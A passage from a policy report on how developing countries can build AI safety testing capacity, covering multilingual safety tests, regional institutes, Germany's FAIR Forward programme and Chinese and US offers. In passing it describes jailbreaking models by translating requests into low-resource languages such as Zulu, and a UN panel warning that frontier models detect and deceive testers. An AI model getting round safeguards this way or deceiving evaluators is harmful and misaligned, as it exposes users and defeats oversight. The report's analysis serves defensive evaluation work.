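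Kenya is the only participant with Swahili as an official language, so it was well placed to judge whether a Swahili question sounded natural and whether an answer was really a refusal. In return, it gained working contacts with eight better-funded testing bodies and instructions that a Kenyan team could reuse. The Swahili work may also save Tanzania and Uganda from having to prepare similar questions themselves. Australia used its own researchers, including some at CSIRO's Data61, a public research group. This suggests that participants contributed staff time rather than paying into a common budget.

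One of the tests was in Telugu, and most Telugu speakers live in India, which is not a member of the network. Testers can therefore cover a country's language without that country taking part, provided they can find native speakers. But India had no say in which harms the participants chose, and caste was not among them.

The exercise also covered only one indigenous African language, Swahili, while Africa has between 1,500 and 3,000 languages by the estimates Dias cites. Companies have since released many new models, so scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to the models people use now. The translated questions and grading rules will stay useful longer if someone pays native speakers to run the tests again.

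Kenya has been a member of the network for two years, but its planned institute does not seem to have a budget. The network does not pay for institutes, but Kenya's case suggests that taking part in joint tests does not by itself lead a government to hire testers.

### The UN panel's brief on languages

In November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on capacity-building. Users can still get around safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, according to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel also reports large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate made the same point about African languages and Caribbean creoles at the summit, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

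A good result in English or French does not show that safeguards work in Jamaican Patois. The panel refers only to "some" languages, however, so safeguards may not fail in every language other than English.

Poor performance and weak safeguards also cause different kinds of harm. A chatbot that misunderstands a question in Luo about bleeding during pregnancy puts the woman who asked at risk. If a safeguard fails in Zulu, criminals anywhere can exploit it by translating their requests into Zulu and the answers back. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) mentions that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is an old model, but any newer model with the same weakness could be exploited in the same way. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for tests in languages that few of their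 citizens speak.

The panel recommends creating evaluation sets with native speakers so that a country can see how systems perform in its own languages and conditions. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel also says that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. A good set of test questions can be reused, whereas a computing cluster ages even when idle. A health ministry, for example, could use the same questions to test each supplier's chatbot and test it again after each update.

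Much of the brief is about general AI capacity. The panel says countries can use existing systems, adapt open models, or build their own. It argues that they can avoid many AI risks by building narrow systems for specific tasks while making sure that frontier models have effective guardrails. This seems a little optimistic. A narrow system for diagnosing crop disease will not stop citizens from using foreign chatbots, and the guardrails on those chatbots are the hardest thing for small states to check. A government that adapts an open model can also weaken its safeguards, and as the developer it then has to test the model itself.

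### Five strategies from Partnership on AI

Tests, audits and certificates are all forms of what Dias calls AI assurance, the process of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Dias proposes five strategies for developing economies.

1. Decide what to assess, starting from a national assessment of AI risks. In South-East Asia this might be fraud, since criminal groups there use AI for scams. Pacific island states are more concerned about the environment and about indigenous languages and data.
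2. Choose methods that suit the context, such as evaluations, audits and certification.
3. Build capacity through AI literacy, infrastructure, skills, and lasting public and private funding.
4. Set the criteria, using a mix of rules, norms and standards that are specific enough to apply but can be adapted.
5. Cooperate internationally, between North and South, among developing countries and through multilateral bodies, so that countries can share knowledge, pool resources and gain more say.

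The list describes the problem well, but a ministry with five specialists cannot do all of this at once. Dias's own suggestion to prioritise "low-hanging fruit such as organizational assurance" is more practical. An official could check whether a supplier keeps incident records, names a responsible person and tests its product before each update. This requires a checklist and a lawyer, but no computing cluster. A company with good procedures can still have an unsafe chatbot, so the checklist would mostly help a ministry decide which suppliers to test first.

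Dias also identifies obstacles that money would not remove, including legal barriers, a lack of political will and the fear of diplomatic backlash. A small state that publishes a bad result about an American or Chinese product may worry about how that product's home government will react. This concern makes joint publication with other countries more attractive.

The evidence comes from desk research, a working group and interviews with 20 practitioners from civil society, assurance firms and universities in Asia, Latin America and Africa. These practitioners know what testers lack, but they are less likely to know what a finance ministry would pay for or why a regulator might do nothing about a bad test result.

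### Regional arrangements in Africa and South-East Asia

Writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Wiaterek and her co-authors think most African countries should begin together. Their proposal relies on the Africa AI Council, which governments endorsed in Kigali in April 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the Council.

Under the proposal, the Council would first convene a temporary working group of AI safety experts already active in Africa. The group would draft a common African position, advise the Council, and represent it at international meetings. It would also recommend a permanent regional task force to study how AI risks appear in African countries and check that models on the market meet safety standards. The task force could build on existing centres such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. As countries set up their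 own units, it would gradually become a forum where those units exchange methods.

The main argument for a regional task force is speed. National AI governance plans often run for 12 to 24 months or longer, and many African states lack the staff to act sooner, so Wiaterek and colleagues expect a regional body to be quicker and cheaper. A lower cost is plausible, but their proposal gives no timetable or budget, and 40 governments could easily take two years to agree on a host, a director and a division of costs.

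They also describe Africa as excluded from the institutes' network, although Kenya was a founding member. The broader complaint is still fair, because Kenya has no mandate to speak for other African states. A simple improvement would be for Kenya to brief those states after each meeting and pass on any test materials the network allows it to share.

A harder problem is that the choice of host could threaten the task force's independence. As of May 2025, the Council had not published an agenda. Smart Africa's director general described the Council's purpose as using AI to transform African economies, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to avoid positions that favor heavy regulation. A task force inside such a council could produce good research but struggle to publish a bad result about a company that was about to invest. Its founders would need to protect its independence from the start,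 for instance with a separate budget and a right to publish.

Singapore, a wealthy state and the network's only member in South-East Asia, has provided much of the initiative in the region. In late 2024 its media development authority, IMDA, worked with the organisation Humane Intelligence on a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make a system misbehave. More than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four large language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages”*.

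This is a cheap way to have many native speakers test a model, and ordinary users may notice insults that an engineer in another country would miss. But testers at a two-month event cannot retest a model after each update, and the host decides which models and harms to include. South-East Asia has about 1,200 languages, so even a permanent regional body would have to leave most of them out.

Participants at Bridgetown suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly provide regional pools of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A regional testing body could use such a pool to run open models and grade large numbers of answers, though it would still need testers. Most of the demand will come from universities and companies that want to build things, and time for testing will be harder to get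 later, so the governments could reserve a small share of the hours for it when they set up the pool.

### A national institute, a regional one or other countries' results

The summit's hosts leaned towards national capacity. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for common approaches to testing. More similar methods would strengthen the case for letting a small state rely on tests done elsewhere.

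| | National institute | Regional institute | Other countries' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, since each state pays for engineers and access | Shared, but members must agree on contributions | Lowest, mainly staff to read and apply reports |
| Staffing | Competes with companies for a few specialists | One strong team, possibly at the expense of national ones | Two or three people who understand test reports |
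| Trust | High at home if it is independent of the ministry promoting AI | Depends on the host state and funders | Depends on the foreign institute and on what it discloses |
| Local languages | Good for the main languages | Good for languages that cross borders | Poor unless native speakers repeat part of the test |

The strongest arguments for a national institute are trust and local knowledge. A Kenyan tester knows what a mobile-money scam looks like and can explain a result to the health ministry in person. Foreign institutes have their own priorities, and some of the best-equipped work for governments that want their countries' AI companies to sell abroad.

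But a country lacks the resources to repeat every test. Where the user lives matters little for some tests, such as whether a model can help someone design a pathogen or break into a network. These tests require rare specialists, sensitive data and close access to the developer. They are also getting harder to run. In its July report, the UN panel warned that frontier models can recognise when someone is testing them and can deceive the tester, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. A new four-person unit in Nairobi is unlikely to catch a model doing this if the large institutes struggle to.

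For these dangerous capabilities, relying on the results of a few well-equipped institutes is the best choice. A poor country would waste its first testing budget by repeating, less well, work that Britain or Singapore has already done. To use that work, a small state needs to know which model version the institute tested, under what settings, and what it could not check.

Developing states should run safety tests in local languages themselves. These tests are cheap enough for a small team, and foreign institutes have little incentive to run them in Luo or Patois. For a language spoken in several countries, such as Swahili, a regional body makes sense. It could write the questions once, train the graders and negotiate access to models for all its members, who would have more bargaining power together if a company refused. Each country would then add questions about its own laws, hospitals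 and scams.

Under all three arrangements, a country still needs its own decision-maker. A regional task force cannot withdraw a chatbot from a Kenyan hospital unless Kenyan law gives it that power, and few governments would agree to this. A country can use tests from elsewhere, but its own regulator must be allowed to treat the results as evidence.

National institutes are therefore a sensible goal for large countries such as Nigeria or Brazil, but a poor first step for most others. A small state could begin with a clause in its contracts for buying AI systems. The clause would require the supplier to hand over existing test reports, name the version each report covers, and let the ministry put a few hundred questions to the system in local languages before release. If the answers were dangerous, the ministry could refuse to pay until the supplier had fixed the system. The clause would cover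 only what the government buys, but a ministry could use it this year with one lawyer and a few part-time graders. A country such as Jamaica could copy the text from a neighbour that had already written one.

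## Germany's FAIR Forward and the AI for Development funders' group

A lawyer and a few part-time graders would not cost a ministry much, but in a poor country a donor would probably have to pay for them at first. Germany has been paying for AI skills abroad for longer than most donors. From 2019 to 2026 its development ministry, BMZ, financed FAIR Forward, a programme in seven countries. When it ended, its staff gave an unusually frank account of their mistakes. Germany also helped to found the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, which reports commitments of more than $100 million. Both have paid for a lot of language data and training, but for very little safety testing.

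### Seven years of FAIR Forward

GIZ carried out FAIR Forward for BMZ. BMZ's factsheet *FAIR Forward* (2022) lists Ghana, India, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda as partner countries. Indonesia joined later. *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), written by the programme's own staff, describes three lines of work.

- Open data and models. Local researchers and start-ups collected speech recordings, crop photographs and forest measurements, and published them for anyone to use.
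- Skills. The programme offered online courses for large numbers of people, and bootcamps and fellowships for small groups.
- Policy. Staff advised governments on AI strategies and helped to write guides, such as a data protection handbook for AI developers in India.

The programme's targets cover datasets, trainees, events and position papers but do not include costs, so the cost per trainee or strategy cannot be calculated from them. GIZ also warns that it compiled the figures "without any independent verification".

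Of 88 data projects, 87 produced a dataset, 51 a model, 47 a pilot and 27 a use case, and only nine reached a sustainable business model. A dataset can be valuable without becoming a business, but the other 79 projects need new funding to continue because the original donor has left.

The least informative figure is the 165 million people who, according to Dubey and colleagues, "would see a benefit" from better AI governance. BMZ's *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation* says that people have already benefited. The number is close to the combined population of Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, and seems to include everyone who lives under a policy, whether or not an official has ever applied it.

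The policy work had some more concrete results. In Rwanda, GIZ gave technical advice on the national AI policy and helped set up a Responsible AI Office to coordinate and oversee its implementation, a step that Kenya's strategy left out. In Indonesia, 23 policymakers took a three-month course on AI ethics and policy design, which led to an AI taskforce that has since contributed to draft policies.

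In South Africa, GIZ supported a framework for assessing the country's readiness for AI, launched in March 2025. Dubey and colleagues call it the first of its kind on the continent and argue that it suits South African conditions better than global rankings do. They may be right about the fit, but UNESCO, UNDP and Oxford Insights already offered assessments of much the same things. In May 2026 the country's national AI policy was still a draft due to go to Parliament.

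FAIR Forward's Responsible AI Assessments, a structured way of finding and reducing an AI system's risks, were the closest it came to safety testing. GIZ helped 13 start-ups and other organisations use them. In Ghana, the developers of a chatbot that explains government policy to small businesses found that it might give outdated information, perform worse in some languages or make up answers. In Uganda, an assessment of an app that estimates coffee harvests from photographs found that the training images came from too few regions.

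These are the right questions, and a health ministry could also ask them about a foreign chatbot. But the organisations were mostly checking products that GIZ had helped them build, whereas a regulator may have to test a product whose maker does not want it tested.

### What went wrong

FAIR Forward's staff published *Lessons Learned* in July 2026. Many of the failures it describes happened because someone paid to build something but nobody had planned for running it.

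Hackathons, short contests in which teams build something from a dataset, rarely led to lasting products. Some organisers were slow to pay the winners, and some winners did not want to publish their work openly. In India, staff spent a lot of time refining the research question and brought senior officials to the closing event, but nobody kept working on the dataset afterwards. An "Africa AI Accelerator" for start-ups lost its technical partner during the pandemic and had no local institution to continue it. Its requirement to make work open source also put off applicants.

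Systems for ministries had similar problems. Access to government records often took much longer than expected, and sometimes the records did not exist in the expected form. In several projects, neither GIZ nor the ministry had a sound plan for maintenance. One company maintained an application for free after its contract ended. This arrangement worked while people needed the application most, but the application then shut down in a disorderly way.

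The data projects had the same weakness. Collecting a good dataset took one and a half to two and a half years, and many teams dealt with maintenance only near the end and had not fully budgeted for it. A safety test would be at least as vulnerable. If nobody pays to update a set of questions about medicines, the ministry will eventually approve chatbots by testing them against outdated medical advice.

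Staff also admit that they sometimes checked for harm too late. In some projects, they helped an institution build a system and only then invited it to assess bias and responsible use. By then it can be too late to fix a basic design choice, such as building a farming tool for large farms when most of its users have small ones. Staff now recommend mandatory assessments from the start of every large project, with enough local expertise to keep them from becoming a burden.

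The lessons on policy are the most relevant to other donors. In several countries, it took three to four years to write, discuss and adopt an AI strategy, and adoption usually depended on an outside event. Staff found that strategies sometimes served mainly to signal awareness of technology. They concluded that donors should put more effort into implementing strategies than into writing them. It helped, for example, that one government put a cost on every action in its plan, and that another country's data protection office built up its staff's abilities while the policy was still in draft. Kenya's strategy, which GIZ supported, does not give costs for its actions.

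The staff's account of their own influence is less convincing. They advise donors to stay in the background because governments are sensitive about foreign influence, and they say that GIZ acted only as a neutral facilitator in one large African country. In Kenya, however, GIZ had more people on the drafting group than the ministry did, which may have been useful but is hard to describe as staying in the background. The staff also report that companies were strongly represented in the drafting of one major strategy, while civil society groups lacked the money and expertise to take part properly.

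### Better fits instead of more seats

FAIR Forward's most quoted result is that it trained more than 256,000 people in AI. According to Dubey and colleagues, 254,127 of them, or 99 per cent, were learners on 53 online courses, which leaves only about 2,300 who learned in some other way. The total also gives little indication of how much the online learners finished. One of the programme's own indicators was much stricter, requiring 16,000 people to successfully complete a course.

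The staff write that capacity-building "is not about more seats, it's about better fits", by which they mean small courses designed around the people they are meant for. Their main example is a bootcamp in AI and data science for women and minority groups, held first in South Africa and then in Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda. The organisers provided childcare, recorded the sessions, and scheduled them around jobs and family duties. They also preferred local teachers, who knew the students' circumstances and could introduce them to employers.

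The bootcamps received almost 8,000 applications for 180 seats, and 136 women and two non-binary people benefited. This supports the case for childcare and flexible hours, because mothers applied in large numbers once the organisers had invited them. But it is weak evidence against offering more seats, since with 44 applicants for each one, the organisers could have filled many more courses of the same kind. Fitting the courses to participants' needs also didn't prevent dropouts, as only 38 of the 60 people who started in South Africa graduated.

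Online courses worked better when a local institution adopted them. Makerere University in Uganda built several into its computer science degree, which gave the courses a steady supply of students and the university a reason to keep the material up to date.

The case for tailoring training to the people who take it is stronger for AI safety than for general skills, because a regulator needs a handful of people who can do a particular job. Thousands of certificates in the basics of AI would not replace a tailored course. For the four testers in Nairobi, a suitable course would use a chatbot that their ministry is about to buy, take place during working hours, and end with a test report that their superior has to read.

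Fit also takes time. GIZ planned its network of African and Asian policymakers for two years, but the most useful exchanges came after three to five, and Indonesian and Indian officials held theirs only in the fifth year. Most grants last only one to three years, according to a white paper described in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026).

### Did 87 per cent of graduates implement a national strategy?

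In a 2025 paper on financing, the United Nations makes the boldest claim for German training. It says that over 87 per cent of graduates of a GIZ course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", and treats this as proof that technical assistance works. It describes a course of five modules in which officials draft rules for regulatory sandboxes, tools for assessing the impact of algorithms, and guidelines for buying AI.

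The claim can't be literally true, because a national strategy is the work of ministries, a cabinet and sometimes a parliament, and no official implements one alone. It is therefore unclear what the number means.

GIZ may have surveyed its graduates, with 87 per cent saying they had worked on a strategy in some way. That would be a respectable result, though "worked on" could cover anything from writing a chapter to attending one consultation. The figure would also depend on who answered, because graduates who had moved to other jobs would be less likely to reply.

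The figure could also mean that 87 per cent of graduates came from countries that adopted a strategy within 18 months of the course, which would make it almost meaningless. If 20 Kenyan officials had graduated in October 2023, all 20 would have counted as successes, including any who never saw a draft, because Kenya published its strategy 17 months later. The percentage might instead refer to countries or institutions, since seven out of eight, for example, is 87.5 per cent.

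Timing is a problem for every interpretation that involves a finished strategy. FAIR Forward's staff found that adoption took three to four years in several countries and that implementation could begin only afterwards. A graduate who took the course in the third year of drafting could still see a strategy adopted within 18 months, but most of the work would already have been done, so little of the result could be attributed to the course.

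The United Nations cites no evaluation or survey for the 87 per cent figure, although it gives sources for many others in the same paper. *Lessons Learned* has a chapter on policy work but does not mention the figure. The closest of FAIR Forward's published indicators is far more modest. It is met if 52 of 70 decision-makers (74 per cent) confirm that the design of AI policies reflected considerations such as data protection and ethical standards. GIZ has trained policymakers in more than one format, so the 87 per cent may come from a survey of a different course.

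The figure is not a sound basis for funding decisions until GIZ or the United Nations publishes the question, the number of respondents and the countries. The Indonesian course has a much better claim to success, even without a percentage. It had 23 participants and led to one taskforce, and an outsider could ask the taskforce what it has written.

### How the funders' group works

At least three separate efforts use the name "AI for Development", so ministry officials could easily confuse them. AI for Development, or AI4D, is a programme of Canada's IDRC and Britain's FCDO, two of the funders behind Kenya's strategy. The AI for Development Funders Collaborative is a wider group that includes both. The United Arab Emirates has a separate "AI for Development" initiative for Africa, according to Khaleej Times.

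The AI4D Funders Collaborative's website has two different lists of members. Both include IDRC, FCDO, BMZ, Japan's aid agency JICA, the Gates Foundation and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is on only one list, and Sweden's aid agency is only on the other. Neither list includes the government of a recipient country, although the group's first principle is to support leadership from the Global South.

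The group says its current commitment is more than $100 million, but does not give the period covered or each member's share. It is therefore unclear how much of this money the members would have spent anyway.

The group is mainly a coordination platform. Members exchange plans and research, and try to resolve overlaps between their projects. They can also pay for different parts of the same project or pool money for a larger one. Joint work begins in "sprints", in which interested members and outside partners design an initiative or coordinate existing ones. Some members then lead each initiative with partners. The current sprint topics are local languages, computing power, gender and inclusion, evaluation, and agriculture.

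This is a sensible way to avoid long negotiations, since Japan does not have to agree to a project that only Britain and Canada want to fund, but a topic needs an interested funder before it gets a sprint. The group invites ministries that want help with testing to get in touch, but it describes no application round or selection criteria from which they could work out what to ask for.

The clearest joint result is the Masakhane African Languages Hub, launched in April 2025. Masakhane is a community of more than 2,000 African researchers working on language technology. FAIR Forward and the collaborative's language group, which included the Gates Foundation, IDRC and FCDO, supported a year of planning led by African experts. The hub has since held two grant rounds across Africa. The funders had hoped to start one or two large co-funded initiatives by early 2025 and came close to that schedule.

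The hub is a good model of coordination because applicants deal with one African institution instead of several foreign ones. It would also suit some safety work. Researchers who can collect and check everyday speech in Hausa could write questions that test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa. The funders would need to add a topic to the next round of grants, but they wouldn't need to set up a new organisation.

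Several of the same donors had already pooled money in the Lacuna Fund, which Germany co-founded. The fund brought together eight funders and more than $20 million to pay for datasets in poorer countries. It made 89 grants, averaging about $225,000 each if nearly all the money went into grants. A review of 47 datasets found evidence of reuse, a more useful measure than downloads, for 60 per cent of them.

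Ghana is an example of coordination by a local institution. Dubey and colleagues describe the country's early AI projects as fragmented and poorly coordinated. GIZ then supported the national strategy, and FCDO helped with its review and adoption. IDRC and GIZ also supported a Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, which has taken on the role of linking the government, universities and donors. The lab can't require donors to share their plans, but it is likely to outlast their projects.

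### How much goes to safety

The published project lists include too few amounts to divide the spending directly. A rough estimate can start from a count of what FAIR Forward produced, assuming that every item cost the same.

| FAIR Forward's published outputs | Number | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Projects producing datasets, models or pilots | 88 | General AI capacity |
| Online courses | 53 | General AI capacity |
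| National and regional strategies and frameworks | 6 | Safety and governance |
| Organisations helped with risk assessments | 13 | Safety and governance |

On this count, 19 of 160 items, or 12 per cent, concern safety and governance. The share would be 21 per cent if those items cost twice as much as the others on average, and 6 per cent if they cost half as much. Including the online courses that cover ethics or data protection would raise the share. Some of the assessments concern projects already in the first row, and the strategies deal largely with growth and skills, so adjusting for these would lower it. A fair guess is probably a tenth, though a generous one would be a fifth.

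The individual entries support a low estimate. GIZ's *FAIR Forward Catalog of Open Source Datasets, AI models and AI systems* (2026) includes data on mangroves in Benin, electricity demand in West Africa and forests in the Congo Basin. GIZ's *Key actions of FAIR Forward with links to key information* (2026) lists business mentoring for AI start-ups and computing support for African innovators among the programme's main activities. None of the Lacuna Fund's 89 grants was for safety; 30 were for language, 30 for climate, 18 for health and 11 for agriculture.

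The share for AI safety capacity in the strict sense is even lower. Dubey and colleagues describe none of the 19 items as a government team that tests AI systems or responds to AI incidents. Rwanda's new office comes closest because it oversees how the government carries out its policy.

Even less information is available about the wider collaborative. None of its five sprints is about safety, though the evaluation sprint could include testing. Governance is one of its four areas of investment. If its members divided their spending as Germany does, about $10 million of the $100 million would go to safety and governance.

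Even this modest sum could achieve a lot if the funders spent it on hiring testers and lawyers. If each costs $50,000 a year, including equipment and access to models, a team of five would cost $1 million over four years, and $10 million would pay for ten teams. The $50,000 figure is a guess, but the small share for safety seems to be less of a problem than spending it on documents and advice.

The funders' priorities are defensible. Many people in their partner countries can't use AI in their own language at all, a government may care more about a farmer's harvest than about a chatbot's failures, and language data can be used later for testing. But the same funders are helping to provide chatbots to farmers, patients and taxpayers, so it is reasonable to expect them to pay for someone who can check the answers.

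### Aid cuts

Aid budgets were shrinking during this period. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, and Canada announced aid cuts later that year. Dubey and colleagues mention "receding public funding" as one of the conditions the field now faces, and argue that reusing open data lets donors achieve more with less.

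National totals do not show what happened to a particular AI programme, because a government can protect a small programme while cutting a large one. FAIR Forward's end in 2026 does not prove a cut either, since aid programmes normally have an end date. The timing is still awkward for the partner countries, because GIZ's advisers helped write strategies in Kenya and Ghana and are leaving just as the slower, less popular work of implementation begins.

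Other funders can pay for the services that remain. GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward products and replication kit for practitioners* (2026) offers an ethics check for AI software and help with designing AI policies, as well as chatbots for public services and climate projects. A ministry can download the guides for free but would need a new donor, or its own budget, to pay for the advisers.

Tight budgets may also change the reasons donors give for their work. In an interview published by GIZ, a BMZ representative called the ministry's AI projects an investment in Germany's international competitiveness and urged German companies to take part. That argument may help defend the budget in Berlin. It suits projects that open a market to German firms, but it is a poor reason to fund a regulator in Accra that might one day block one of their products.

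### The African Development Bank and UNDP

A larger source of money may be coming. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and UNDP began to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative in a first group of five countries in October 2026. They aim to mobilise a billion dollars or more. In development finance, "mobilised" money often includes other investors' money, so the sum is not the same as a grant budget.

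The initiative looks more like a new channel than an addition to an existing one. Neither the bank nor UNDP is listed as a member of the funders' collaborative, and African governments were already planning their own $60 billion fund. The United Nations has also proposed a platform where all such funders would share their plans. An African finance ministry could soon be dealing with the initiative, the collaborative, the African fund and the UN platform.

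Whether the new initiative duplicates earlier work will depend on what it pays for. There is little overlap in data centres and power supplies, because the bank can lend for these on a scale that the collaborative's grants can't match. Duplication is more likely in advice, since UNDP already has its own country assessments and FAIR Forward has left behind strategies, datasets and trained people in five African countries. Starting from these instead of another assessment would save the bank and UNDP a year or more and spare ministries from answering the same questions again. Joining the collaborative's regular exchange of plans would require very little of them.

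The bank could reserve a small part of each infrastructure loan for safety. The government would repay that part with the rest of the loan, since a testing team could not repay a loan itself. At the salaries assumed above, one per cent of a $50 million data centre loan would pay for five testers for two years.

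## Competing offers from China and the United States

Germany and the African Development Bank can pay for AI projects, but companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models. Both governments want developing states to use their own companies' models, but they offer little help to a ministry that wants to test a chatbot. China offers training, models that anyone can download, and membership in a new international organisation. The United States closed its aid agency in 2025 and now mainly offers public finance for buying American systems.

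### China's resolution, plan and training

China and the United States at first supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on building AI capacity in developing countries. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that both passed unanimously and that more than 140 countries co-sponsored the Chinese resolution.

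The resolution calls for cooperation between rich and poor countries and among poor ones. It also stresses that such help should fully consider the needs, policies and priorities of developing countries, according to *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), written for the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries. This is close to the principle of country ownership. But the resolution is not binding, so nobody is obliged to pay.

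In September 2024, China issued an action plan on AI capacity-building that covers infrastructure, industrial uses, skills, data and safety. It promised to hold ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on the subject at the United Nations, an informal circle of interested delegations. The group can prepare common positions but has no money to distribute.

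The training has since grown. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Mills cites a UN advisory body, which found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives in 2024. If China divided its 1,000 places a year evenly among those countries, each would get eight or nine.

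Training eight people a year would transform a small regulator if they learned to test models and returned to jobs that let them do it, but would make little difference if each spent two weeks touring laboratories. China's pledge does not specify which kind of training the courses will provide, and FAIR Forward's record suggests that the number of places will be a poor guide to their value.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

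On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) confirms the number, and RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists all 29. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and ten African states, among them Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia and Zambia.

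Eight more countries signed two weeks later, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Dominica, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29.

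The agreement includes safety as an aim. According to the Chinese ministry's summary, it commits the organisation to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that Kazakhstan's government published a draft for public comment that refers to common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only.

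*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Standards could cover safety tests, but none of the three functions would provide a member with a tester or help it investigate an incident.

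A Chinese research institute describes a more ambitious role for WAICO. In its account, summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, WAICO would coordinate rules for classifying the risks of large models, detect deepfakes and respond to AI attacks that cross borders. The account also mentions a dedicated fund for training and computing in developing countries. If members build all this, WAICO will do more for AI safety capacity than most of the donors covered so far. But the institute gives no sum for the fund, and the official summaries mention neither a fund nor a budget. Until China publishes a budget, a finance minister can't know what membership will cost or bring in.

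The organisation is nonetheless moving fairly quickly. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November 2026, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a self-published post that relays a foreign ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesman said the work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building. Members have also held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* (Tehran Times). The proposal suggests that the founders had not planned such a department.

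China presents WAICO as a response to poorer countries' requests for AI to be a public good and for a say in its rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave this some support, telling the founding conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed "a seat at the table". Membership also has no conditions on a country's political system, which matters to governments that Western donors avoid.

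The argument about exclusion is sound, and rich countries are mostly to blame for that exclusion. The network of AI safety institutes still had only one low- or middle-income member in 2026, while WAICO had dozens within weeks. But membership is worth less if the host controls the agenda. China proposed the organisation, houses it and keeps the treaty, and the state that pays for most of an organisation's work usually has a large say in it. Members could test how equal they are to China by asking WAICO to publish safety evaluations of Chinese models.

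### What the United States offered before and after 2025

In September 2024 the US State Department announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies together promised developing countries more than $100 million in model access, computing credits, training and help with building local datasets. Nearly all of this was for general AI capacity. Much of it was in kind, so the total depends on how each company prices its own credits.

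Four months later the new Trump administration froze foreign aid. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency. On 1 July USAID stopped running foreign assistance, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes.

USAID's work on AI was modest but more closely related to safety than the partnership was. The agency had an action plan for responsible AI, published a playbook on using AI in development, and assessed the digital systems of partner countries, including Kenya. It had also joined Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation in a plan to fund AI projects in Africa. Much of its AI spending was part of larger health or farming projects, so there is no reliable total for what ended. The staff in its country offices, who knew which official to call, are probably harder to replace than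 the funding.

A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose to the Commerce Department a complete package of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or farming. If officials choose a package, it can receive government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

The security measures in the American order are useful because they should make a system harder to break into. But the order does not require the seller to train the buyer's regulator, let the buyer's government test the system, or report incidents like the Medicare intrusion. It also directs American officials to support foreign rules that favour the use of American AI and to watch for regulations that hold back American products. A regulator in Lusaka could therefore receive advice on AI rules from officials whose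 job is to keep those rules light.

A ministry could still ask for its own clause on testing and incident reports, ideally before the government signs the loan, and a consortium that wants the contract may accept one.

The United States also publishes some safety research that anyone can use. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The models are now old and the center had an interest in the result, but the evaluation gave ministries considering DeepSeek a useful, free warning.

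### The American case against UN governance

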